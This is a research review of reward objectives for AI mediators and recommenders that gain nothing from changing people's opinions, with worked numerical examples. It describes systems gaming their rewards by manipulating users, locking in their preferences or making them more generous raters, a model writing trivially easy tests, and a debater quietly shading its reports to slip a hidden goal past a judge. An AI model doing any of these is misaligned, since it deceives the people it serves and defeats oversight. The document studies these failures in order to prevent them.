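No such comparison exists between how accurately people understand an opponent and how much their own opinions change, the pair that matters most for a training objective. The nearest evidence, from the authenticity judgements in Michigan, gives no sign that better imitators change their minds more. It is reasonable to expect opinions to change somewhat when an opponent knows something relevant, and little when the difference comes from values or personal history. Researchers could test this prediction by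 adding a few questions to experiments they already know how to run.

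## Can an objective be written that gains nothing from changing people's minds?

A developer can write such an objective by scoring each proposal as people would have judged it if the system had left their opinions alone, so that persuasion doesn't raise the score. But the system may still change minds by accident, and the objective doesn't reward it for correcting mistakes people already believed. The developer also has to estimate how people would have judged a text using the opinions they held before reading it. The other designs that researchers have compared either reward influence that people would object to or rule out help that they would welcome.

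### Rewarding, penalising and forbidding influence

Suppose Brian might soften his opposition to the road charge after using an AI mediator. A developer can remove the reward for influence, so that the mediator scores no better if he does, or penalise influence, so that it scores worse. The developer can also forbid influence, accepting only a mediator that leaves Brian with the view he would have held without it.

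A mediator will behave differently depending on whether its objective leaves influence unrewarded, penalizes it or bans it, though people often confuse these aims. Explaining Asha's reasons to Brian will sometimes change his mind. If influence is only unrewarded, the mediator can explain her reasons freely. If influence is penalized, the mediator scores better by leaving out her most convincing reason, and if it is banned, the mediator may have to leave out all of them.

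### Which Bob should do the judging?

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while the system learns to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step to earn reward, and adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates what happens. Each step then goes as follows.

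1. The world is in state s and the person is in cognitive state θ.
2. The system takes an action a.
3. The world moves to a new state s′ and the person may move to a new θ. Both can depend on what the system did.
4. The step earns a reward R_θ(s, a, s′), which depends on whose θ does the judging.

An ordinary model has only one reward function, so the fourth step requires no choice. When a person's reward function can change, the developer must choose which version to use: the one the person had at the start, the one they have now, the one they will have at the end, or the one they would have had without the system.

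In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original self. Bob's original self and his conspiracy-theorist self rate these actions very differently.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

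Suppose the developer lets Bob rate each step as it happens and adds up the ratings. The original Bob rates the first conspiracy theory −100, and the new Bob rates each later one +100. Over H steps, the system earns −100 + 100(H − 1) by showing him a conspiracy theory every time and 10H by doing nothing. Over two steps that is 0 against 20, so the system does better by leaving Bob alone. From three steps on, it does better by showing him conspiracy theories, which earns 100 against 30 over three steps and 800 against 100 over ten.

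Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple settings where the person has two possible selves, nothing happens by chance, and the change can't be reversed. If the system can get more reward per step after changing the person than it ever could otherwise, changing them is the best strategy over a long enough period.

Adding up the ratings treats ratings by different selves as if they were on the same scale, so a higher total may not mean that Bob is better off. In another of the paper's examples, a person's original self gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them, while their influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by making the person a more generous rater. A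 mediator could do the same by putting Asha and Brian in a good mood before asking for their ratings.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences removes the incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because three steps of conspiracy theories then score −300 and three steps of inaction score 30. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the same rule gives 300 for more conspiracy theories and −300 for stopping. If he began to lose interest, the system would gain by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again every few months might not help, because if he were still locked in, he would ask for more of the same.

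Lock-in is a problem for mediators too. Suppose Brian opposes the charge because he thinks plumbers will pay £15 a day, but the council has already exempted them. A mediator that scores everything by his starting view will keep writing to suit that false belief.

Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences can still reward the system for changing them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even though he would hate being one. By his original preferences, the best thing an assistant can do is push him into poetry and keep him there, although this would make him want to stop.

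### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of who should judge. The table's third column assumes that Bob starts as his original self and uses the system for at least three steps.

| Objective | Who judges | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Rewards changing people into easier or more generous raters |
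| Final reward | The person at the end | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in starting preferences, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Left alone | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
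| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Left alone | Rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to know which self is right |
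| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

The final-reward objective has the least protection against influence. Even over a single step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns 100 from the changed Bob, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a reply after reading it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. The researchers note that both comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions.

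Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable"), accepts a way of behaving only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those that qualify, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This rule can still allow the system to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But if even one reachable self would object, as the original Bob does, the system must not intervene.

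Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be very useful. Their survey relies on counterexamples and doesn't prove that no good objective exists. A counterexample shows that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The researchers also chose the payoffs, and they say that readers may disagree with their judgments about which outcomes are bad.

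They also give a more general argument that would apply to further objectives. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates while tired and loves once she has energy. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and 100 for later ones. Any formula that uses only those ratings must treat Diana and Bob alike. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone therefore needs information beyond those ratings.

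That argument is sound, but it depends on how little the model records. A model that also recorded how a person's mind changed could distinguish a trick from a good argument. It could also represent whether the person wanted help to change. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express this directly, which they list as a limitation.

Later work addresses this point but does not settle it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and argue that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable. They propose that a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person. One limit caps the conflict it may create among the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps how much the person would later regret the whole process.

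The second limit has the same flaw as final reward, because the Bob who became a conspiracy theorist has no regrets. Protecting him would depend on the other proposed limits, on manipulation and distorted beliefs. Somebody would also have to decide how much conflict or regret is too much. Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a sketch and haven't tested it on people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a whole population, where norms change and people also influence each other.

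### A mediator's temptation

A mediator between Asha and Brian faces a small version of Bob's problem. Asha is at 8 on the road charge and Brian is at 2, and each rates a text out of 10 by how close it is to their own view. The mediator has three drafts. The first is a plain compromise at 5. The second proposes the same compromise but argues for it so well that Brian moves to 5 as he reads. The third proposes a charge that exempts work vans, which both rate 8 out of 10 without changing their minds.

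| Draft | Total rating after reading | Total rating from starting views |
|---|---|---|
| Plain compromise | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Persuasive compromise | 7 + 10 = 17 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Exemption for work vans | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Scoring drafts by the ratings people give after reading them favors the persuasive compromise, even though the exemption is better mediation. The table doesn't show how the persuasive draft changed Brian's mind. It may have misled him, or he may have learned from it that the council had already exempted plumbers. A good remedy would stop the mediator from gaining by misleading people, but wouldn't discourage it from informing them.

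### Would a short horizon help?

The simplest remedy is to stop the system from planning far ahead. This works in Bob's case because influence brings no gain over one or two steps. It could also work for a mediator that talks to Brian over several turns. Suppose pressing him annoys him, so that the total rating drops from 14 to 12 for two turns, but he then gives in and it rises to 17 for every later turn. Over three turns, the ratings add up to 12 + 12 + 17 = 41 if the mediator presses him and 42 if it leaves him alone. Over four turns, they add up to 58 if it presses him and 56 if it doesn't. A system that looks only three turns ahead therefore gains nothing by pressing him.

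But a short horizon does not prevent a persuasive compromise, which changes Brian's mind in the same step in which he rates it. The Habermas Machine works more like this single-step case.

Shortening the horizon can even make things worse. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A mediator with a short horizon might likewise choose a vague text that everyone signs today, even though they will be arguing about its meaning next month.

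A system can also have a longer horizon than it appears to. A recommender that picks one video at a time still takes later steps into account if it picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the developer keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same strategy as a system that plans ahead. A mediator that picks each message by how much agreement it predicts at the end of the session would have the same problem.

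In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the safety of a short horizon without making the system short-sighted. Training rewards each action separately, but part of the reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests. The model trained with MONA didn't, and its programs did better on tests the researchers had held back.

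For a mediator, the overseer could reward a question about Brian's work because the answer will probably help later. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method can't fix sycophancy and that the system still gains by manipulating whoever approves its actions. Little has changed, then, if Brian is the overseer. An independent overseer would be harder to win over, but one who values agreement might approve of persuading him. The system may also perform worse, since it won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

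### Ignoring what comes through changed opinions

A more precise remedy leaves the system free to plan but doesn't count anything it gains by changing people's opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call opinions a "delicate" part of the world because it is hard to say which ones the system should promote, and deliberately changing them can easily do harm. The developer draws a diagram of what causes what and marks the delicate parts. The system then scores each action by the reward it would have brought if those parts had followed their natural course.

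Their illustration is a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the developer marks the person's position as delicate, the robot calculates its reward as though the person were still standing there. It gains nothing by pushing them, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the robot will take the short way, because it still responds to changes in the delicate part of the world even though it has no reason to cause them.

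For the mediator, the developer would mark Asha's and Brian's opinions of the charge as delicate. The persuasive compromise then scores 14, the same as the plain one, and the exemption wins with 16. The mediator can still tell Brian anything, but it gains nothing if he changes his mind about the charge. The developer could leave Brian's beliefs about Asha unmarked, so that the mediator could still earn a reward for helping him understand her.

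A path-specific score goes further than judging the result by people's starting views. Suppose the charge needs both Asha's and Brian's votes. By their starting views, adopting it is worth 6 points to Asha and −2 to Brian, so it adds 4 to the score. The mediator can earn those 4 points by persuading Brian to vote yes, even though his new views don't count in the score. A path-specific score instead uses the vote Brian would have cast if his opinion had stayed on its natural course. That vote is no, so persuading him earns nothing.

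Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may still change even though their method removes the reward for changing them. They tested it on simulated recommender systems. With path-specific scoring, users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, whether or not the system gained anything from the change.

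The method is therefore safe only if opinions are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, because people already face many competing attempts to influence them. Evidence from conversations with AI is mixed. Kim and colleagues found no detectable change in people's opinions when a chatbot simply disagreed with them. But opinions shifted in the Habermas Machine trials, although nobody had rewarded the system for changing people's later answers.

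This gap also explains an apparent disagreement between researchers. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence someone only if it gains through changing them. Carroll and colleagues count any influence that the best-scoring behaviour causes, including side effects. Derek's assistant has an incentive only by Carroll and colleagues' definition. It earns its reward from the poetry, and his unhappiness is a by-product, so ignoring any reward that comes through his changed preferences would not prevent it.

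In practice the hardest part is estimating Brian's natural course. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the developer simulate what would have happened under a trusted default system, apply a rule for how opinions usually drift, or freeze the opinion as it was at the start. Freezing is easiest for a mediator, which can record Brian's view before he sees anything. But if he reads a new traffic forecast halfway through, the frozen view is out of date. Experiments alone can't establish the effects beyond a single step, so the estimate for a long conversation would depend on assumptions about how people's minds work.

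Even if Brian's initial view is frozen, it doesn't show how he would have rated a text he hadn't yet seen. If the mediator shows him the text and asks, he gives his rating after the text has had a chance to change his mind. The mediator could instead predict his rating from what he wrote beforehand, but a reward model like the Habermas Machine's is trained on ratings that people gave after reading, so its predictions include the effects of persuasion. It would be safer to ask Brian at the outset about specific features, such as exemptions and prices, and score each draft by his answers, but this would miss any good idea that nobody had thought to ask about.

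### Penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) account for influence in the score. They train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change the users' preferences, then compare the predicted change with two "safe" alternatives. In one, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, their preferences develop as they would if the recommender chose items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

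The final score adds up how much people would engage with the recommendations under their actual, initial and natural preferences. The results below are from simulations with access to users' true preferences, and show how a recommender that planned ahead behaved with and without the terms for initial and natural preferences.

| Engagement judged by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
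| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender changed users so that they liked what it offered, although their earlier selves would have got nothing from it. With the penalty, it served all three versions of them fairly well. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating them. The results therefore show that the method can work where the problem exists, but they don't show how common the problem is.

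A penalty of this kind can be written for the mediator as

score = rating after reading − k × (rating after reading − rating from the baseline view)

Here k is the strength of the penalty, and the baseline view is what the person would have thought without the mediator. If Brian's view would otherwise have stayed at 2, the drafts score as follows.

| Draft | k = 0 | k = 2/3 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
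| Plain compromise | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Persuasive compromise | 17 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Exemption for work vans | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The 2022 paper gives the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to k = 2/3. That is enough for the exemption to win. But if nobody had thought of the exemption, the mediator would still do better by persuading Brian, because a penalty this weak reduces the reward for influence without removing it. At k = 1, the rating after reading cancels out and only the baseline view counts, so persuasion earns nothing. Above 1, the mediator loses points by persuading him.

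At k = 2 the mediator also loses points by telling Brian the truth. If he moves from 2 to 5 because he learns that plumbers are exempt, the draft that told him scores 11, and the mediator would do better not to tell him. At k = 1 it has no reason either to hide the fact or to mention it. None of these settings separates good influence from bad, because the formula includes only Brian's final position and the position he would otherwise have held.

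The baseline can also penalize a mediator for leaving someone's view unchanged. Suppose Brian would have read about the exemption in next week's newspaper and moved to 5 anyway. If he is still at 2 at the end of the session, a penalty on any departure from the natural course would count that against the mediator. It also isn't obvious what "without the mediator" means for two people in a dispute. They might have avoided each other, or had a row that pushed them further apart. Compared with that row, a mediator that kept them calm would have influenced both of them.

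A ban on influence has all these difficulties and leaves no room for error. It would reject the persuasive compromise and any draft that told Brian something new and relevant. If the ban also covered his beliefs about Asha, it would rule out mediation altogether, since a mediator is supposed to change what the two know about each other.

### Written rules, and what accuracy leaves open

Rules about how a system may influence people can draw the distinction that the scores don't capture. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how each company's models should behave, both contain such rules. The February 2025 Model Spec barred models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows the company's model Claude to change people's beliefs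 with evidence and well-reasoned arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases.

Such rules would let the mediator tell Brian about the exemption for plumbers but forbid it to suggest that his late father, who drove a van, would be ashamed of him. This matches most people's sense of fairness much better than measuring how much he changed his mind. A rule about the model's own agenda is less clear when the agenda belongs to someone else, such as a council that set up the mediator to get an agreement.

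A written rule also doesn't change the reward. If ratings given after reading still decide it, the persuasive compromise still earns 17, and the developer has to catch every version that breaks the rule. Williams and colleagues found that using another AI model to filter out harmful training examples sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A rule is likely to hold up better when breaking it doesn't raise the score.

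Developers might try to enforce the rules by adding a reward for accuracy. Suppose the persuasive compromise works by exaggerating the traffic forecasts, and the developer gives a bonus of half a point to any draft with no false claims. The exemption then scores 16.5, still below the persuasive draft's 17. A bonus of 2 points puts the exemption ahead, 18 to 17. But the mediator could then rewrite the persuasive draft using only true facts that favour one side. If the new draft changed Brian's mind as much as the old one did, it would score 19 and beat the exemption again.

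Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this kind of freedom in AI debate, where two systems argue in front of a weaker judge. They write a debater's total reward as

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is success at the official task, Ψ is success at some other goal, and λ is how much the other goal counts. The judge in their model can't detect very small errors, so a debater can shade each of its reports slightly and still win with a correct verdict. Over many rounds, the shading can reveal a good deal about a matter that the judge was never asked to consider. This is a mathematical result about hidden information, and the researchers didn't test whether it changes anyone's opinions. But it shows that checking the verdict, and even the approximate accuracy of each report, can leave room for a second goal.

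Holland and colleagues propose that the opposing debater look for small biases that persist across many rounds, which reduces the room for bias but doesn't eliminate it. Something similar could work for mediators. A single text would not show that a mediator had picked its facts to suit one side, since any short text has to leave something out. But an auditor who read several hundred of its texts on road charges could check whether the facts it left out usually favoured the drivers.

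## What would a reward for mutual understanding have to contain?

A reward for mutual understanding would have to score how accurately each person describes what the other believed before the AI got involved. Changing people's minds would then not raise the reward directly, though it could still do so indirectly. The reward would also need questions about the reasons behind those beliefs, a later test taken without the AI's help, and a comparison with people the AI didn't help. Nobody seems to have published a system that trains on how well real people understand each other. The closest attempts use simulated people, who are still a poor substitute.

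### Three ways to a perfect score

Suppose Ann and Ben rate their support for the road charge from 0 to 10. Ann is at 3 and Ben is at 7, but each exaggerates the other's view. Ann thinks Ben is at 10, and Ben thinks Ann is at 0. Each guess is off by 3, so the total error is 6.

Suppose a developer rewards a mediator for reducing that total, and compares each guess with what the other person thinks at the end of the session. The mediator can reach zero in three ways. It can teach Ann that Ben is at 7 and Ben that Ann is at 3. It can persuade both of them to move to 5, and tell each that the other has moved. Or it can leave their guesses alone and push Ann to 0 and Ben to 10, which makes those guesses correct. The third way turns a moderate disagreement into the largest one the scale allows, yet it receives the same reward as the first.

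The remedy is to record both views before the mediator says anything, and to ask afterwards what the other person thought at the start.

| Route | Views afterwards (Ann, Ben) | Guesses afterwards (Ann's, Ben's) | Error against later views | Error against starting views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3, 7 | 10, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Teach | 3, 7 | 7, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade both to 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 4 |
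| Push them apart | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 0 | 6 |

The third row assumes that Ann and Ben each think the other was always at 5. The error of 4 is still lower than if the mediator did nothing, because 5 is closer to the truth than the caricatures were. But the mediator could get the same error by telling each of them that the other was at 5 and leaving their own views alone, so persuading them doesn't reduce the error any further.

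### What starting views leave open

A mediator could also teach Ann and Ben each other's starting views and then persuade them both to move to 5. The error against their starting views would be 0, the same as for teaching alone, so persuasion would neither raise nor lower the reward. This is probably right, since one of them may have changed their mind for a good reason.

Persuasion can still raise the reward indirectly if it makes people easier to teach. Suppose Ann stops listening when she hears that Ben supports the charge, so teaching alone only reduces her error from 3 to 2. If the mediator first weakens her opposition to the charge, she keeps listening and her error falls to 0, so persuading her adds 2 points to the reward. A path-specific score would remove this gain, but the developer would have to estimate how much Ann would have learned if her opinion hadn't changed.

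The mediator could also reduce the error by changing Ann's and Ben's own views, because people guess others' views partly from their own. It could persuade Ann to move up to 7 and Ben to move down to 3. If each assumes that the other has always thought as they now do, Ann guesses 7, Ben guesses 3, and the error is 0. They have swapped sides without learning anything about each other. A mediator is unlikely to manage this exactly, but a milder version is plausible. If Ann guesses Ben's view from her own, moving her towards his starting view also improves her guess.

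### Reasons, in both directions

Asking about reasons would expose most of these lucky guesses. Suppose Ben divides ten points among his reasons, giving 8 to better buses and 2 to clean air. The mediator won Ann over by talking about clean air. Ann assumes Ben felt the same, so she guesses that he gave 9 to clean air and 1 to buses. She has his position exactly right, but her guesses about his reasons are off by 7 points each, for a total error of 14 out of a possible 20.

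Ben's real reason may not be on the developer's list. He could add it, but an entry about a late father's van would stand out and reveal the answer, so the developer would have to mix in equally personal reasons from other people. Reasons can also change during a conversation, which is another argument for recording them at the start.

The score must also cover both directions, and adding the two errors doesn't quite do this. If the mediator removes Ann's error and ignores Ben's, the total is 3, the same as if it halves both, so it would work on whichever person was easier to teach. Squaring the errors before adding them fixes this, because the one-sided result then scores 9 and the balanced one 4.5, but one person who won't learn can dominate the score. Counting only the larger error would be stricter, but the mediator would earn nothing for helping Ann until it had also helped Ben, so training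 would get little feedback.

### Testing people without the AI

If Ann can ask the mediator for the answers during the test, her score shows only what the mediator knows. Research on AI tutoring shows how strongly training can push a system towards handing over answers. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor a simulated student in maths. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and the tutor earned

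reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if an AI judge objects to the teaching, otherwise 0)

With λ at 0, the reward depended only on the student's success. Training raised the student's success rate by 36 percentage points, but it also raised the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution, from 29.3 to 89.5 per cent. With λ at 0.75, the tutor gave away the solution in 10.6 per cent of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 25 points.

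Telling Ann that Ben is at 7 is part of a mediator's job, unlike giving a student the answer in a maths lesson, which defeats the purpose of the lesson. Coaching becomes a problem when the mediator knows which ten questions Ann will be asked and drills her on the answers. The developer can prevent this by hiding the questions from the mediator and including some about new situations.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a large study of AI tutors, shows how to set up such a test. It gave 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor, or unrelated videos. The tutors saw each student's mistakes on a first test but never saw the second test, which students took unaided. The researchers randomized the order of the two tests so that an easier second test wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

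Hidden questions make the first questionnaire longer, because Ben has to answer them all before he meets the mediator. His answers to hypothetical questions may also be unreliable. If the developer asks him some of them twice and his answers differ by a point on average, nobody should expect Ann's predictions of his answers to be much closer than that.

Ann might also memorise Ben's answers and forget them by the weekend, so it helps to test her again later. The delay can change the result considerably. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used an AI learning system scored 22.8 percentage points higher straight after the lesson than before it, compared with 15.7 points for those who used a plain chatbot. Among those tested again four weeks later, the gains were 18.9 and 14.7 points, so the new system's lead had shrunk from about 7 points to 4. A delayed test takes the developer longer and loses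 some participants, and Ann may learn about Ben from somebody else in the meantime.

Free-text answers need a judge. Strangers who see only Ann's restatement and Ben's original text are better judges than Ben, because the mediator could win his approval by flattery or persuasion but has no contact with them. An AI judge costs less, but a mediator can learn to exploit its weaknesses during training. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore used a judge from a different model family for the final test.

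### Compared with what?

Ann and Ben might come to understand each other better just by talking, or by answering the same questions twice. To find out what the mediator adds, a developer needs similar pairs who don't use it. If E_A and E_B are the two people's errors, the score becomes

gain = average of (E_A² + E_B²) without the mediator − average of (E_A² + E_B²) with it

Suppose pairs like Ann and Ben who chat on their own finish with errors of 2 each, and pairs with the mediator finish with errors of 1 each. The gain is 8 − 2 = 6. Measuring from the starting errors of 3 each would have given 18 − 2 = 16, but most of that improvement would have happened without the mediator. The drawback is that the score now describes a group of pairs, so it is a noisy guide to whether any particular conversation went well.

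A mediator that can choose whom to help can raise its score without getting better at mediating. If the developer rewards a low final error, it will pick people who already understand each other, such as old friends. If the developer rewards improvement, it will pick people who badly misunderstand simple views. It can also annoy people who are hard to help until they leave. The developer should therefore assign pairs at random and count a pair that quits as having learned nothing, even though people sometimes quit for reasons unrelated to the mediator.

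People who volunteer to talk with political opponents may be easy cases. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how much American partisans disliked the idea of talking to the other side about immigration. On average, people found three minutes with a live opponent about as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes contemplating their own death, compared with 5.06 minutes for an AI opponent. A mediator trained on people who sign up for such conversations may be of little use to everyone else.

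The developer should also check that the result stays the same when the two sides swap places. In one version Ann opposes the charge and speaks first, and in another she supports it and speaks second. If people always end up understanding the case against the charge less well, whoever makes it, the mediator is probably favouring supporters. Unequal gains alone don't prove this. In the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats' accuracy improved about three times as much as Republicans' in standardised terms, but Democrats had started out much less accurate.

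A related check is to ask both camps what they think of the mediator's explanations. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines a neutral AI response as one that wins high and balanced approval from people on opposing sides. Stray tested 20 issues with 7,434 participants and found that responses could win high approval from both sides on every issue. A large gap in approval would be a warning, though approval doesn't measure accuracy. These checks at least double the number of sessions, and a gap can sometimes appear because one side's reasons are harder to explain.

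### Influence before the first recording

Scoring guesses against people's starting views works only if the mediator did not influence those views. Suppose it conducts the opening interview and asks Ben, "So you want cars out of the city?" He gets carried away and records a 10. Ann's caricatured guess of 10 is now correct before the session has begun. If the reward counts improvement, the mediator could also gain by making the first guesses worse. It might tell Ann that supporters of the charge are mostly zealots, then correct her an hour later.

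A fixed form, which both people fill in before any contact with the mediator, would prevent this. It should record their guesses as well as their views. The mediator would still need to interview Ben to learn the views it has to explain, but that interview wouldn't count towards the record. However, someone who has never thought about road charges may invent an opinion just to complete the form.

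The problem returns with repeated use. If the mediator moves Ann and Ben to 5 this month and the developer records new starting views next month, the second session will be easy, so persuasion in the first session is rewarded in the second. Keeping the original record avoids this, but the record gradually goes out of date. The developer could instead train on each session separately, so that nothing the mediator does this month can earn a reward next month. Even then, Ben may have discussed the charge with another copy of the same model before he saw the form.

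### Can simulated people do the practising?

Training usually takes thousands of conversations, and many methods run the same conversation several times and reinforce whatever went best. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, for example, ran eight conversations for each maths problem. Ann and Ben can't repeat their first meeting, so it is tempting to replace them with language models playing two people who disagree.

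The best evidence on whether this works comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant on different simulated users and had 283 people use the assistants for writing tasks. When the simulated user was a model that had simply been told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained original only 50.6 per cent of the time, so the training had no benefit they could detect. The figure was 58.1 per cent when the simulated user had learned from real people's messages to chatbots.

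The failed training looked successful when the first assistant was tested with the simulated user it trained with, as AI judges' scores for their conversations rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the more realistic user it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. Testing a mediator on simulated people it hasn't trained with is therefore an easy way to catch some failures. *PEARL* (2026) did this for a maths tutor, which kept gains of 11 to 15 points with other simulated students. But simulated students may share the same faults, so passing the test doesn't show that a system will work with people.

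One shared fault is that simulated users are too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave all their information at once and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best scored 76, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The models also rated the assistant too highly, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18 per cent of the scale.

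Training a simulator on real messages doesn't guarantee realism either. UserLM-8B, one of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, scored only 62 even though it was trained on real chatbot conversations, much like the successful simulator in the other study. It is a small model, and the customer-service tasks were unlike most of its training data. For a mediator, the most useful data would probably be conversations between people who actually disagree, which are much scarcer than requests for help with an essay.

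The score depends on what happens to people's opinions, so the simulated Ann also has to change her mind when the real Ann would. Current models are bad at this. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), Chen, Chen and Li used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. They gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies, one marked and one unmarked, and asked about each reply separately. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. Some unmarked replies may have gone unread, which would make the models look worse than they are.

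The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted arguments that had failed with the real person, whereas GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had worked. A mediator that practised on Gemini would learn that people are easy to persuade, and one that practised on GLM would learn not to try persuading them. People responded better to replies that added something new, while the models favoured replies that stuck closely to the original post.

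Simulated opponents also tend to be caricatures. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans more than people do when they guess. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitating real users of X exaggerated users on both sides, but right-leaning users more. If simulated Bens are usually at 10, Ann's wild guess will usually be right, leaving the mediator nothing to correct. The left-right difference could also produce the kind of bias that swapping sides is supposed to detect.

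A simulated Ann needs realistic mistakes as well as realistic opinions. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could reproduce what American partisans wrongly believe about each other. Giving the models a short description of a person's age, party and so on wasn't enough, but long life stories in interview form brought their answers up to 87 per cent closer to the real distribution. That is encouraging for setting up the first questionnaire. But the study compared survey answers, so it doesn't show whether a simulated partisan would learn from a conversation as a real one does.

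### Predicting who has understood

A developer could instead test a limited number of real people and train a reward model to predict their scores from the conversation. The mediator would then be trained to raise the predicted scores. As with any reward model, optimising hard against it would exploit its errors. If people who say "I see, so it's the buses you care about" usually do well on the test, the reward model will learn to predict higher scores when that sentence appears, and the mediator will learn to get people to say it, whether or not they would do well on the test.

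The amount people say is also an unreliable sign of how much they understand. In the maths part of the tutoring study by Northcutt and colleagues, students who sent more messages got more practice questions right, and those who got more right learned more. In *AI Cosmos*, the amount of interaction was only weakly related to learning. A predictor trained on lessons like the maths ones might reward a mediator for keeping Ann talking.

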